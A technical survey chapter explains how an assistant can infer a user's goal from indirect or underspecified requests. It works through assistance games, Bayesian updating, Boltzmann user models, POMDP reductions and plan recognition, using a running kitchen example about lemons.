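# Inferring User Goals from Indirect Requests in Assistance Games

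## Indirect requests and the assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. A user and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the user knows what earns it. The assistant has to infer this from what the user does and says. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its current form, and researchers have since applied it to robots, construction games and assistants based on large language models. The main difficulty is that people seldom say why they want something.

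A user cooking beside a kitchen robot says, "Are there any lemons?" The user may be about to make lemonade, may need a lemon for grilled fish, or may be checking what has run out for a shopping list. "Yes, two" is a correct answer in all three cases, but whether the robot should also fetch the lemons, and what it should do after that, depends on the user's goal.

### Indirect and underspecified requests

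An indirect request is an utterance whose literal form differs from what the speaker wants done. The standard example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about the hearer's abilities. Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) lists a range of such forms, including "Is the salt near you?" and "I want the salt", and points out that speakers sometimes mean them literally. A parent who leaves a child at a station and asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" may only want to check that the child knows. In another of the paper's examples, which is similar to the lemons example, a customer asks a shop clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk asks how many the customer wants. The clerk has inferred the customer's goal and adopted it, and could have done so even if the customer had planned to get the steaks without help. An utterance can therefore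 be good evidence of a goal without being a request.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung et al., 2026) uses a scale from cross-cultural linguistics that divides requests into direct, conventionally indirect and non-conventionally indirect. A conventionally indirect request contains a stock phrase, such as "Can you", that identifies it as a request. A non-conventionally indirect request can be recognized only from the situation. "It's cold in here", said to get someone to close a window, is non-conventionally indirect, and so is "Are there any lemons?", if it is a request. On the paper's test of 102 illustrated dialogues, the models became less accurate as the requests became less direct.

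An underspecified request omits details that the right response depends on. A direct request can be underspecified, as in "Make something with these lemons," and an indirect one can be fully specified, as in "Could you hand me the lemon beside the sink?" Many requests are both indirect and underspecified. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a user puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request is phrased as a question and doesn't say how many of each to get, but the assistant can infer the number from the plates.

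Some writers use "underspecified" more narrowly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has several readings, and underspecified only if the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing. By that standard the lemons question is ambiguous, since the doubt is about the user's intent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count both as underspecification in *AM-Bench*, a test of software agents. The wider sense suits the kitchen better, because the robot's one problem is that it cannot yet tell what would help.

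In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) coded 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Indirect forms rose from 34.3% to 41.7% of the prompts that asked for something. Among requests for a task, the share that only implied the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Polite phrasing does not explain the rise, since questions like "Can you translate this?" fell from 24.8% to 12.4% of the indirect prompts, while sentence fragments and text pasted without any instruction grew from 23.8% to 40.0%. Longer conversations account for part of the change, because a follow-up can rely on earlier messages, but among opening prompts alone the share with an implied action still rose from about 32% to 45%. Shared conversations may differ from private ones, and the users of 2025 were partly different people, so the figures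 are better evidence that indirect requests are increasing than of how common they are. The figures also miss indirect requests like "Are there any lemons?", because a coder who saw only those words would classify them as a question for information, which counts as direct.

### Goals, plans and reward functions

What exactly is the robot supposed to infer? The literature gives three answers, and they are easy to run together.

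A goal is a condition or a set of end states that the user wants to bring about in the current task, such as a jug of lemonade on the table. A plan for reaching it is either a sequence of actions (take out the lemons, squeeze them, add sugar and water) or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible situation. A reward function assigns a score to states and actions, so it can express how much sweetness justifies using a spoonful of sugar, or whether the last lemon should go into the jug or be saved for the fish.

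Any goal can be turned into a reward function, but not every reward function can be turned into a goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) turns a goal into a reward of 1 in every state that satisfies it and 0 in every other state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of a reward without such a goal. A user wants office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the user knows. A robot that can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each should make the mixture if θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item the user prefers. The robot only needs to learn how much the user values paperclips relative to staples, and no end state marks the task as finished.

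The AM-Bench results show why the difference matters in practice. Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks, removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints, and ran 20 combinations of language model and control software on every version. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the rules fell by 73.0 points. The test is severe on both measures, since nobody answered agents that stopped to ask, and the graders enforced rules the agents had never seen. Still, an agent can reach the right end state in a way its user would have forbidden, and the goal alone doesn't rule that out.

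### Bayes' rule in the kitchen

Suppose for now that the robot only has to choose among the three goals. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal g after an utterance u:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) · P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) · P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before the user spoke. P(u | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with goal g would say u. The sum in the denominator is over all goals and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

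These numbers are illustrative. It is early evening, and the robot starts with probabilities of 0.2 for lemonade, 0.5 for grilled fish and 0.3 for the shopping list. It assumes that a user making lemonade would ask about lemons with probability 0.6, and a user grilling fish with probability 0.3. For a user writing a shopping list the probability is only 0.1, because that user could ask about anything in the larder. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives posteriors of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The question fits lemonade best, but grilled fish is still the most probable goal because its prior was much higher.

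Then the user takes out the sugar. The robot uses the old posteriors as its new priors and repeats the calculation with the likelihood of this action under each goal.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the question | After the question | Likelihood of taking out sugar | After the sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Grilled fish | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
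| Shopping list | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The robot can help before it is certain of the user's goal. Based on the question alone, taking the lemons out of the fridge is useful for two of the goals, which have a combined probability of 0.90. Fetching the grill pan is useful with probability 0.50 and fetching a jug with probability 0.40, and a wrong guess leaves the user with something to put away. Once the sugar is out, fetching the jug will probably be useful.

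The likelihoods are assumptions about the user that must be chosen before Bayes' rule can be applied, and together they make up the user model. Suppose the robot had assumed that people who write shopping lists ask about lemons as readily as people who make lemonade, with a likelihood of 0.6 instead of 0.1. The same question would then have given probabilities of 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40, with the shopping list as the most probable goal. The sugar would have corrected the mistake (lemonade rises to 0.74), but a robot that had already added lemons to the list would not have helped the cook. By multiplying the two likelihoods, the second update also assumes that the sugar depends only on the goal and not on the earlier question.

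### Where the likelihoods come from

A designer can estimate likelihoods by watching many users, but data on a new user are scarce at the start. The usual substitute is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a choice becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Here, s is the current situation, θ is what the user wants, and Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a now and acting sensibly afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions available to the user. The parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that a β near zero describes a user who chooses at random, and that as β grows without limit, the user takes only the best action, or chooses evenly among the best if several are tied.

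The sugar likelihoods in the table follow from a simple case of the formula. The user has three possible actions, taking out sugar, oil or a pen. Each suits one of the goals and is worth 2.08 units more for that goal than the other two actions are. With β = 1, the suitable action has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, because exp(2.08) is about 8. Seeing the user take out sugar then raises the probability of lemonade from 0.40 to 0.84. With β = 2, the suitable action has a probability of 0.97, and the same observation raises lemonade to 0.98. With β = 0.5, lemonade rises only to 0.65, and with β = 0 the robot learns nothing. The robot's confidence after the same user action therefore depends on β, which the designer chose.

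The formula is easier to apply to actions than to words. Planning software can calculate what taking out the sugar contributes to making a jug of lemonade, but it is much harder to calculate the value of phrasing a question one way rather than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how likely an utterance is, given what the user is planning.

### The game, element by element

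Bayes' rule updates an estimate of what the user wants, but it does not determine what the robot should do or how the user should act when a robot is present. The assistance game covers all three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the players the human, H, and the robot, R, and define the game by the following elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the fridge, on the counter and in the bowl |
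| A^H and A^R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Asking, squeezing, opening a cupboard; fetching, answering, waiting |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | If the robot fetches the lemons, they are on the counter |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ, which are static and which only the human observes | Lemonade, fish or list, with any preferences about how to get there |
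| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ; both players receive it | High when the jug is full, a little lower for each wasted step |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ; both players know it | The priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | Lemonade now is worth more than lemonade in an hour |

At the start, the state and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to find out what θ is and the human has a reason to make that easy, without either motive being programmed separately.

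The original definition doesn't treat language separately, so "Are there any lemons?" is just one of the human's actions. In later versions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a set of possible utterances, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the conversation so far in the state.

The entry for Θ contains two strong assumptions, that θ is static and that the user observes it. The game therefore can't represent a user who gives up on lemonade halfway and decides to bake a cake, or one who is still deciding what they want. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics, but they may not hold for cooks.

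### Fixing the user turns the game into a POMDP

In the full game, each player's best policy depends on the other's. The robot's inference from the question about lemons depends on when users ask it, and the benefit to a user of asking depends on how the robot will respond.

One way out of the circle is for the designer to fix a user model, which gives the probability of every user action in every state under every θ. The user then becomes part of the robot's environment instead of a second player. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the robot sees s but never θ. Each user action is an observation with a known probability under each θ. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the state is hidden. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the proof of this equivalence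 to Shah and colleagues (2020). Solving the POMDP gives the best possible assistance for the modeled user, but how well it serves the actual person in the kitchen depends on how accurately the model describes them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a different reduction, which keeps both players. They imagine a coordinator who cannot see θ and who gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want lemonade, take out the sugar; if you want fish, take out the oil". This too is a POMDP, and it shows that the robot's current probabilities for θ are all it needs to retain from the past. But even with only ten possible user actions and three goals, the coordinator has 10³, or 1,000, rules to choose from at every step. The result also assumes that the human and the robot could agree on their policies before the game began, which a person who walks into the kitchen has not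 done.

The version with a fixed user is the older of the two. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the user's goal. The 2006 workshop version had tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with seven recipes and twelve participants. The assistant knew the recipes but not which one the participant was making. It started from a Boltzmann model of the user, updated the probabilities of the seven dishes after each action, and opened cupboards or fetched ingredients based on them. Participants needed about 60% of the actions that a perfect cook would have needed alone. The saving was smaller than in a simpler maze task. Most of the recipes shared ingredients and a wrong ingredient had to be put back, so the assistant often did best by waiting. The experimenters assigned the dishes. In earlier informal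 trials, people had chosen their own goals, and some had changed them midway.

Users in this older model are unaware of the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the model as a special case of their game. They make the human a player so that the human can have a reason to teach the assistant.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A POMDP is easy to write down but usually very hard to solve. The robot's probabilities can take infinitely many values, and a complete solution has to prescribe an action for every set of values that might come up, including those that only an unlikely series of moves would produce. If each player has ten actions, five rounds allow 100⁵, or ten billion, different histories.

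Finding the best assistance is hard even when only the goal is hidden. In the journal version of their paper, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Finding a good approximate answer can also be hard. For games in which the same two parties interact repeatedly, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient algorithms whose guarantee approaches a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would achieve. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

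These results describe the worst case, and kitchen tasks are rarely that hard. In the hard cases of the 2014 proof, which Fern and colleagues themselves call pathological, the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. A cook who takes out sugar reveals a good deal about the goal. This is why a crude shortcut worked well for the researchers. At each step, the assistant picks the action with the best average value over the possible goals, as if it would know the goal for certain straight afterwards. The drawback is that such an assistant never acts in order to learn something, so it would never ask a question.

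Approximate methods have since been applied to much larger problems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for house-building in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰; earlier studies had used fewer than 20. A neural network predicts the user's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated user, the assistant cut the number of blocks the user had to place or break from about 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. The size of the problem therefore no longer rules the approach out, but the approach still needs a user model close enough to real people, the other requirement Laidlaw and colleagues name.

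Four approaches fill that gap. Plan recognition treats the utterance as one step in a plan and looks for plans that it would fit. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the user's behaviour as evidence of a fixed reward function. A third approach uses words and actions together to infer a joint plan in which the user and the robot each have a part. The most recent approach uses a language model to propose candidate goals in ordinary words, so nobody has to list goals such as lemonade, fish and shopping in advance.

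The approaches differ on four questions. The first is whether the robot should infer a goal or a reward function, and whether either stays fixed while the user cooks. The second is how well users plan and what they believe, since someone who asks for lemons may not know about the bottle of lemon juice behind the milk. The third is whether users choose their words to help the robot understand them, and the fourth is when the robot should stop inferring and ask.

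## Plan recognition: the request as a step in a plan

A cook who needs to know whether there are lemons can open the fridge or ask someone. Plan recognition treats both as actions the cook chose to advance a plan. Perrault and Allen explained indirect requests this way. In their account, every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can succeed, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pass the salt, for example, a person must first have it, and afterwards someone else has it.

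Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, had already described requesting and informing in this format, so that one plan could contain both words and physical acts. In Perrault and Allen's version, the precondition of a request is that the speaker wants the hearer to do something, and the effect is that the hearer wants to do it. A request also has a body, the step that carries it out, in which the hearer comes to believe that the speaker wants the thing done. The hearer then has to decide whether to cooperate.

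### Five hypotheses about speakers and hearers

Perrault and Allen start from five hypotheses:

1. People act to reach goals, and some of their goals are changes in what other people believe or want.
2. People can often tell what others are doing and why. Much of being helpful consists in adopting another person's goal and working towards it.
3. A speech act succeeds only if the speaker intends the hearer to recognize the intention behind it, and the speaker must think that the hearer probably can.
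4. People know all this about one another, so a speaker can intend the hearer to infer a goal as well as to recognize an action.
5. A speaker can therefore perform one speech act by performing another, for example by asking a question and relying on the hearer's helpfulness to bring about the effects of a request.

The main attraction of the theory is that it needs no separate mechanism for indirect speech. The first two hypotheses would be needed anyway to explain how people help each other without speaking.

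The third hypothesis comes from philosophy. J. L. Austin observed that a person who says "I do" at a wedding is taking part in a marriage rather than reporting one, and he came to regard all utterances as actions. Paul Grice explained a speaker's meaning in terms of the speaker's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates his account with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to treat that recognition as part of his reason for believing it. Grice's own contrasting case is Herod, who shows Salome the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But her reason for believing it is the head itself, so Grice counts this as showing her that John is dead rather than meaning it.

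### From a question to a request for the salt

A planner works from a goal to actions that would achieve it. Perrault and Allen turn the planner's rules round, so that a hearer can work from an action to the goal. Four of the reversed rules are enough for many indirect requests:

- **Action-effect:** someone who wants to do an action probably wants its effect.
- **Precondition-action:** someone who wants a condition to hold may want to see an action done that requires it.
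- **Body-action:** someone who wants to carry out the body of an action may want to perform that action.
- **Know-positive:** someone who wants to know whether a thing is true may want it to be true.

A matching know-negative rule covers people who hope the answer is no. Each rule only suggests a plausible next step, and none is logically valid. Each also has a nested version, because speakers know that hearers reason this way. For example, a speaker who wants the hearer to recognize that the speaker wants an action done probably also wants the hearer to recognize that the speaker wants its effect.

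Suppose someone at dinner asks, "Do you have the salt?" The hearer has it, and both of them know this. The hearer can reason as follows.

| Line | The hearer's conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speaker is asking me to say whether I have the salt | None: this is the literal form |
| 2 | The speaker wants me to recognize a wish for an answer | Action-effect |
| 3 | The speaker wants me to recognize a wish to know whether I have the salt | Action-effect, nested |
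| 4 | The speaker wants me to recognize a wish that I have the salt | Know-positive, nested |
| 5 | The speaker wants me to recognize a wish that I pass the salt | Precondition-action, nested |
| 6 | The speaker is requesting that I pass the salt | Body-action |

Line 2 gives the effect of asking, and line 3 gives the effect of an answer. Line 4 is the least certain step, since people also ask about things they don't want. Line 5 follows because having the salt is the precondition of passing it. The body of a request to pass the salt requires the hearer to recognize that the speaker wants it passed, so the last rule leads to line 6.

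The hearer could also have stopped at line 2, which matches the body of a literal question. Perrault and Allen use heuristics to choose between such readings. They lower a candidate plan's rating if an action already under way has false preconditions, if a later action is one its agent cannot perform, or if a later action would only produce something that is already true or that the planner does not want. When one step allows several incompatible conclusions, they divide the step's rating among those conclusions. At the dinner table, the speaker already knows that the hearer has the salt, so an answer would achieve nothing and the literal reading gets the lower rating.

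Another heuristic is to prefer the nested rules, on the assumption that a hearer should attribute an intention to the speaker wherever possible. This heuristic does not apply when the nested rules lead to several incompatible conclusions, because the speaker could not have relied on the hearer to choose the right one.

The heuristics also explain why "Do you know that the train is late?" can inform someone that the train is late, but "Do you believe that the train is late?" cannot. Under the know-negative rule, the speaker of the first question would be revealing the delay in order to keep the hearer unaware of it, which is absurd. That leaves only the positive rule, under which the speaker is informing the hearer of the delay. With the second question, the speaker might hope for either answer, so the question is taken literally.

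The linguists Gordon and Lakoff had proposed a simpler theory, in which rules link particular sentence forms directly to requests. Under these rules, a speaker can make a request by stating a wish or by asking whether the hearer is able or willing to act. Perrault and Allen object that the rules miss "Is the salt near you?" and do not explain why "Do I want the salt?" is never a request. Their own rules count the first question as a request because the hearer must be near the salt to reach it, and can pass it once they have reached it. They exclude the second because people do not learn about their own wishes by asking someone else.

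Perrault and Allen tested the theory with a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. It handled all the examples in their paper, but they had chosen those examples to illustrate the rules, and passengers at a station want only a few kinds of thing. They also list cases that the theory gets wrong. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request and "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally is not, yet both produce the same chain of inferences. Expectations can also override the chain. An interviewer who asks each candidate "Can you write a sort/merge?" wants to know whether they can write the program, not for them to start writing it.

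Another weakness of systems of this type, according to *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, is that they assume the person asking shares their beliefs about the actions involved. When those beliefs differ, the system often fails to find the plan and cannot give an appropriate answer.

### Inferred goals and intended requests

Suppose a customer asks a shop clerk, "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk answers, "How many do you want?" The clerk has concluded only that the customer wants steaks. To recognize a request, the clerk would have to conclude that the customer wants the clerk to fetch the steaks and wants the clerk to recognize this.

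A hearer can give the same help whether they infer what the speaker wants or recognize a request for it. In Perrault and Allen's example, "Do you know the secret?", one hearer can take the words as a yes-or-no question, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and reveal it to be helpful. Another can recognize a request for the secret and comply. The difference matters most when the hearer does nothing, because the second hearer has then turned down a request, while the first has only failed to volunteer the secret.

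Researchers call these two tasks keyhole recognition and intended recognition. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In keyhole recognition, the observer infers the plan of someone who takes no account of being observed, as if watching through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the observer infers what the person intends it to infer. Albrecht and Stone distinguish the two by whether the person is aware of the observer, and report that the vast majority of methods assume no awareness. Awareness is a weaker condition than Grice's, since a cook can know that a robot is in the room and still open the fridge only to get the milk.

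By Perrault and Allen's heuristic, the robot should take "Are there any lemons?" as a question and treat anything beyond the answer as help that it has chosen to offer. In the salt example, the literal question had no purpose because both people knew the answer. Here, the cook may not know whether there are lemons, so the question could be meant literally. The nested rules also lead to several possible plans, since lemons are needed for both lemonade and fish. The robot can still fetch the lemons, as the clerk would, but it shouldn't assume that the cook has asked for them.

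*Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) defends this broader kind of cooperation as a model for today's dialogue systems. It says that people work out the reasons behind an utterance, tell the speaker what they need to know to succeed, and sometimes offer to act themselves. In its restaurant example, a single reply names the restaurant that meets the user's conditions and asks for permission to book it.

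### Running a planner in reverse

Perrault and Allen's ratings rank candidate plans but don't give the probabilities a robot needs to choose between a jug and a grill pan. Their program also needed rules for building up a plan one inference at a time. Many later systems instead compared observed actions with a library of known plans. Albrecht and Stone note that such libraries can be tedious to write and may lack the plan a person is following.

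*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the plan library with a list of possible goals and a domain model, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. The observer uses planning software to generate plans from these. A goal explains the observed actions if at least one optimal plan for it contains them in the order they were observed.

In one of their examples, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and an agent may be rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick up T from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions to spell, and only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes those three moves, so the observer concludes that the word is "tray".

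This method keeps or rejects goals without estimating how likely each one is, and it assumes that the agent never wastes a move. If a cook opens the wrong cupboard, the observer could reject the true goal, or every goal on the list.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced the strict test with a comparison of costs. For a goal G and observed actions O, they define

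P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β · Δ)

Δ = cost(G, O) − cost(G, not O)

Here, cost(G, O) is the minimum cost of a plan that reaches G and contains the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between. cost(G, not O) is the minimum cost of a plan that reaches G but does not contain the observed actions in order. The parameter β has the same role as in Boltzmann rationality.

Each goal requires two calls to the planner, one for each cost, so a list of 20 goals requires 40 calls. The method first attaches a marker to every observed action. The marker becomes true only if the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner must reach G with the last marker true in the first call and false in the second. Any standard planner can solve both problems without modification.

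The formula gives the odds r of the observations under each goal. Their probability is r/(1 + r), which Bayes' rule combines with the prior.

In the kitchen example, suppose that every plan for lemonade includes taking out the sugar. Then no lemonade plan can avoid the observed action, so Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. For grilled fish or a shopping list, taking out the sugar is one wasted action. If it costs 1 unit and β is 1, the odds are exp(−1), or 0.37, and the likelihood is 0.27. After the question, the robot held probabilities of 0.40 for lemonade, 0.50 for grilled fish and 0.10 for a shopping list. Seeing the sugar taken out raises the probability of lemonade from 0.40 to 0.71. The robot no longer needs someone to supply the likelihood of each action under each goal, but it does need the costs and β.

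Ramírez and Geffner use a grid example to show why they compare with a plan that avoids the observations rather than with the optimal plan overall. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. It has three possible goals: one straight above it, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three, so comparing with the optimal plan can't distinguish them. But the agent could have started towards the left or right goal with a sideways move without lengthening its path, while any first move other than up would have lengthened the path to the goal straight above. Comparing with plans that avoid the upward move therefore shows that the move is better evidence for the goal straight above.

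### The Noisy Walk

In Ramírez and Geffner's main illustration, the Noisy Walk, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and walks to one of six goals, A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves have a cost of 1, and diagonal moves have a cost of √2. The agent reaches E by a roundabout path that is not part of a lowest-cost plan for any goal, so the 2009 method would reject all six.

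After six steps, the shortest path to A that includes the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The shortest one that does not include it has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 6 − 2√2, or about 3.17, compared with only 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, for goal C. If A and C were the only two goals, with equal priors and β = 1, the calculation would be as follows.

| Goal | Δ | Odds, exp(−Δ) | Likelihood, r/(1 + r) | Posterior |
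|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.17 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.437 | 0.304 | 0.88 |

The path is somewhat wasteful for both goals, so both likelihoods are below one half, but it is much more wasteful for A. With β = 0.5 the posterior for C is 0.70, and with β = 2 it is 0.99. When the priors are equal, the goal with the smallest Δ has the highest posterior whatever the value of β.

With all six goals on the list, A, B and C lead for the first three steps. C and D lead after step 7, and by step 11 only E is left. The observer finds the true goal late because the agent spends much of the walk heading elsewhere.

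### How often the planner finds the goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. A program chose a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and revealed a sample of the actions in that plan. The next table gives the results with a planner that always finds an optimal plan. Each percentage is the share of problems in which the hidden goal was among those rated most likely, and the last column gives the average number of goals with that top rating.

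| Domain | Goals | 10% of actions seen | 30% seen | 50% or more seen | Goals in first place at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0 |
| Carrying keys across a grid | 7.5 on average | 75% | 100% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Student activities on a campus | 2 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 1.3 |
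| Kitchen | 3 | 88% | 93% | 100% | 1.3 |

In the kitchen, the three goals were preparing breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the observer saw only which objects the agent took and which appliances it used. The plans had about eleven actions, so 10% is roughly one action. After that action, the hidden goal was among the most likely in 88% of problems. A random choice of the same number of goals would have included it in about 42%. The perfect score for the word puzzles at 10% is less impressive than it looks, because six of the 20 words typically tied for most likely.

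The exact planner was slow, taking between 78 and 488 seconds for an average kitchen problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than two seconds and was just as accurate on these problems. In the word puzzles, where a good plan is harder to find, this faster planner missed the hidden word every time at 10% and half the time at 30%.

Computer-generated agents, not people, produced the actions in these tests, and in four of the six domains they followed optimal plans. The campus and kitchen agents followed suboptimal plans, which is a fairer test, but the observer still had the right model of every action. The scores also depend only on the ranking of the goals, so they don't measure whether a goal with a probability of 0.88 is correct 88% of the time. A robot would need accurate probabilities to decide whether to fetch something early.

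### What the method takes for granted

The domain model must be correct, every action must have only one possible outcome, and the true goal must be on the observer's list. If the cook is making a lemon cake and the list contains only lemonade, fish and shopping, the observer will still divide all the probability among those three wrong goals. A later section covers language models that can propose goals outside a fixed list.

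The formula assumes that people prefer lower-cost plans. Ramírez and Geffner consider this very reasonable, although people who search only a few steps ahead may miss the lowest-cost plan. They are more cautious about a second assumption, that the single best plan of each type accounts for nearly all of the probability. Suppose that four plans for a goal have the same cost and only one contains the observed actions. If the agent chooses at random, the observations have a probability of one quarter. The formula gives one half because it compares the plan that contains the actions with only one of the three that don't.

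The assumption that matters most for indirect requests is that the agent and the observer both know the complete starting state. A cook who already knows what is in the fridge learns nothing by asking "Are there any lemons?", so as a way of getting information, the question would be a wasted action under every goal. An observer could add requests to the domain model, following Cohen and Perrault, but the model would still lack the ordinary reason for asking a question. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, relaxed this assumption by letting the agent see only part of the state, so actions can serve to gain information.

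A domain model makes it easier than a library does to plan for several goals at once. If the cook wants both lemonade and grilled fish, the planner can look for one plan that achieves both, including any steps they share. A library with a separate plan for each provides no general way to combine the plans.

### Helping while the goal is still uncertain

A robot that has recognized a user's goal must still decide how to help. In several earlier systems, the assistant identified the goal and passed it to a separate planner, so an early mistake affected all its later actions. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026), presented at the planning conference ICAPS, describes an assistant that instead keeps using the probabilities of all the goals while it acts.

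Their test world is a grid of rooms with locked doors and coloured keys. A simulated actor has to reach one of two to six possible goals, and a helper can fetch keys and open doors for it. The helper divides the actor's task into subtasks, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. At each step, it compares the actor's movements with the shortest path to each subtask, using the same exponential penalty for extra cost as Ramírez and Geffner. It also compares the number of remaining subtasks with the smallest number each goal requires. Together, the two comparisons give a probability for each goal. Whenever someone picks up a key or opens a door, the actor may change its route, so the helper restarts inference with its current probabilities as the priors.

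To choose an action, the helper calculates how many steps each available subtask would save the actor under each goal, and weights the savings by the probabilities of the goals. It then moves towards the subtask with the highest expected saving. Picking up a key saves no steps by itself, so the helper assigns it the saving from opening the door it unlocks. In one example, an actor that would need 17 steps alone reaches its goal in 11 after the helper unlocks a door. Like the shortcut that Fern and colleagues used, the rule never makes the helper act to learn more about the goal. It also ignores the helper's own effort.

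Shen and colleagues compared five helpers on 500 problems.

| Helper | Average steps saved | Problems with any saving |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its probabilities throughout | 13.7 | 65% |
| Commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold | 12.0 | 62% |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 | 45% |
| Commits to the most likely goal after six actions | 9.9 | 58% |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | not compared |

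The most informative result is in the third row, where a helper that did not infer the goal, but calculated which doors would be useful on average, achieved almost three quarters of the best helper's saving. The helper that committed to a goal after six actions did slightly worse than the one that inferred nothing. An actor on its way to one goal often passes close to another, and a helper that has committed to the wrong goal never reconsiders. The threshold helper had the same weakness, but with only two possible goals it saved 14.5 steps, against 14.4 for the helper that kept updating.

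Shen and colleagues then made some of the actor's actions random. When half were random, the actor needed 144 steps alone, 78 with the helper that treated all goals as equally likely, and 76 with the one that kept updating those probabilities. An erratic actor benefited more from help, but hardly any of the benefit came from knowing the goal. When 40% of the actions were random, the threshold helper did slightly better, with 64 steps against 65.

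The helper could walk through walls and the actor could not, so a robot in a real building would probably save its user fewer steps. The actor was a program that followed the kind of plan the helper expected, apart from added noise. It never spoke or chose its movements to show the helper where it was going, so this was keyhole recognition. To make use of "Are there any lemons?", such a helper would need a model in which asking takes effort and changes what the user knows.

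## Inverse reinforcement learning: the request as evidence of a fixed reward function

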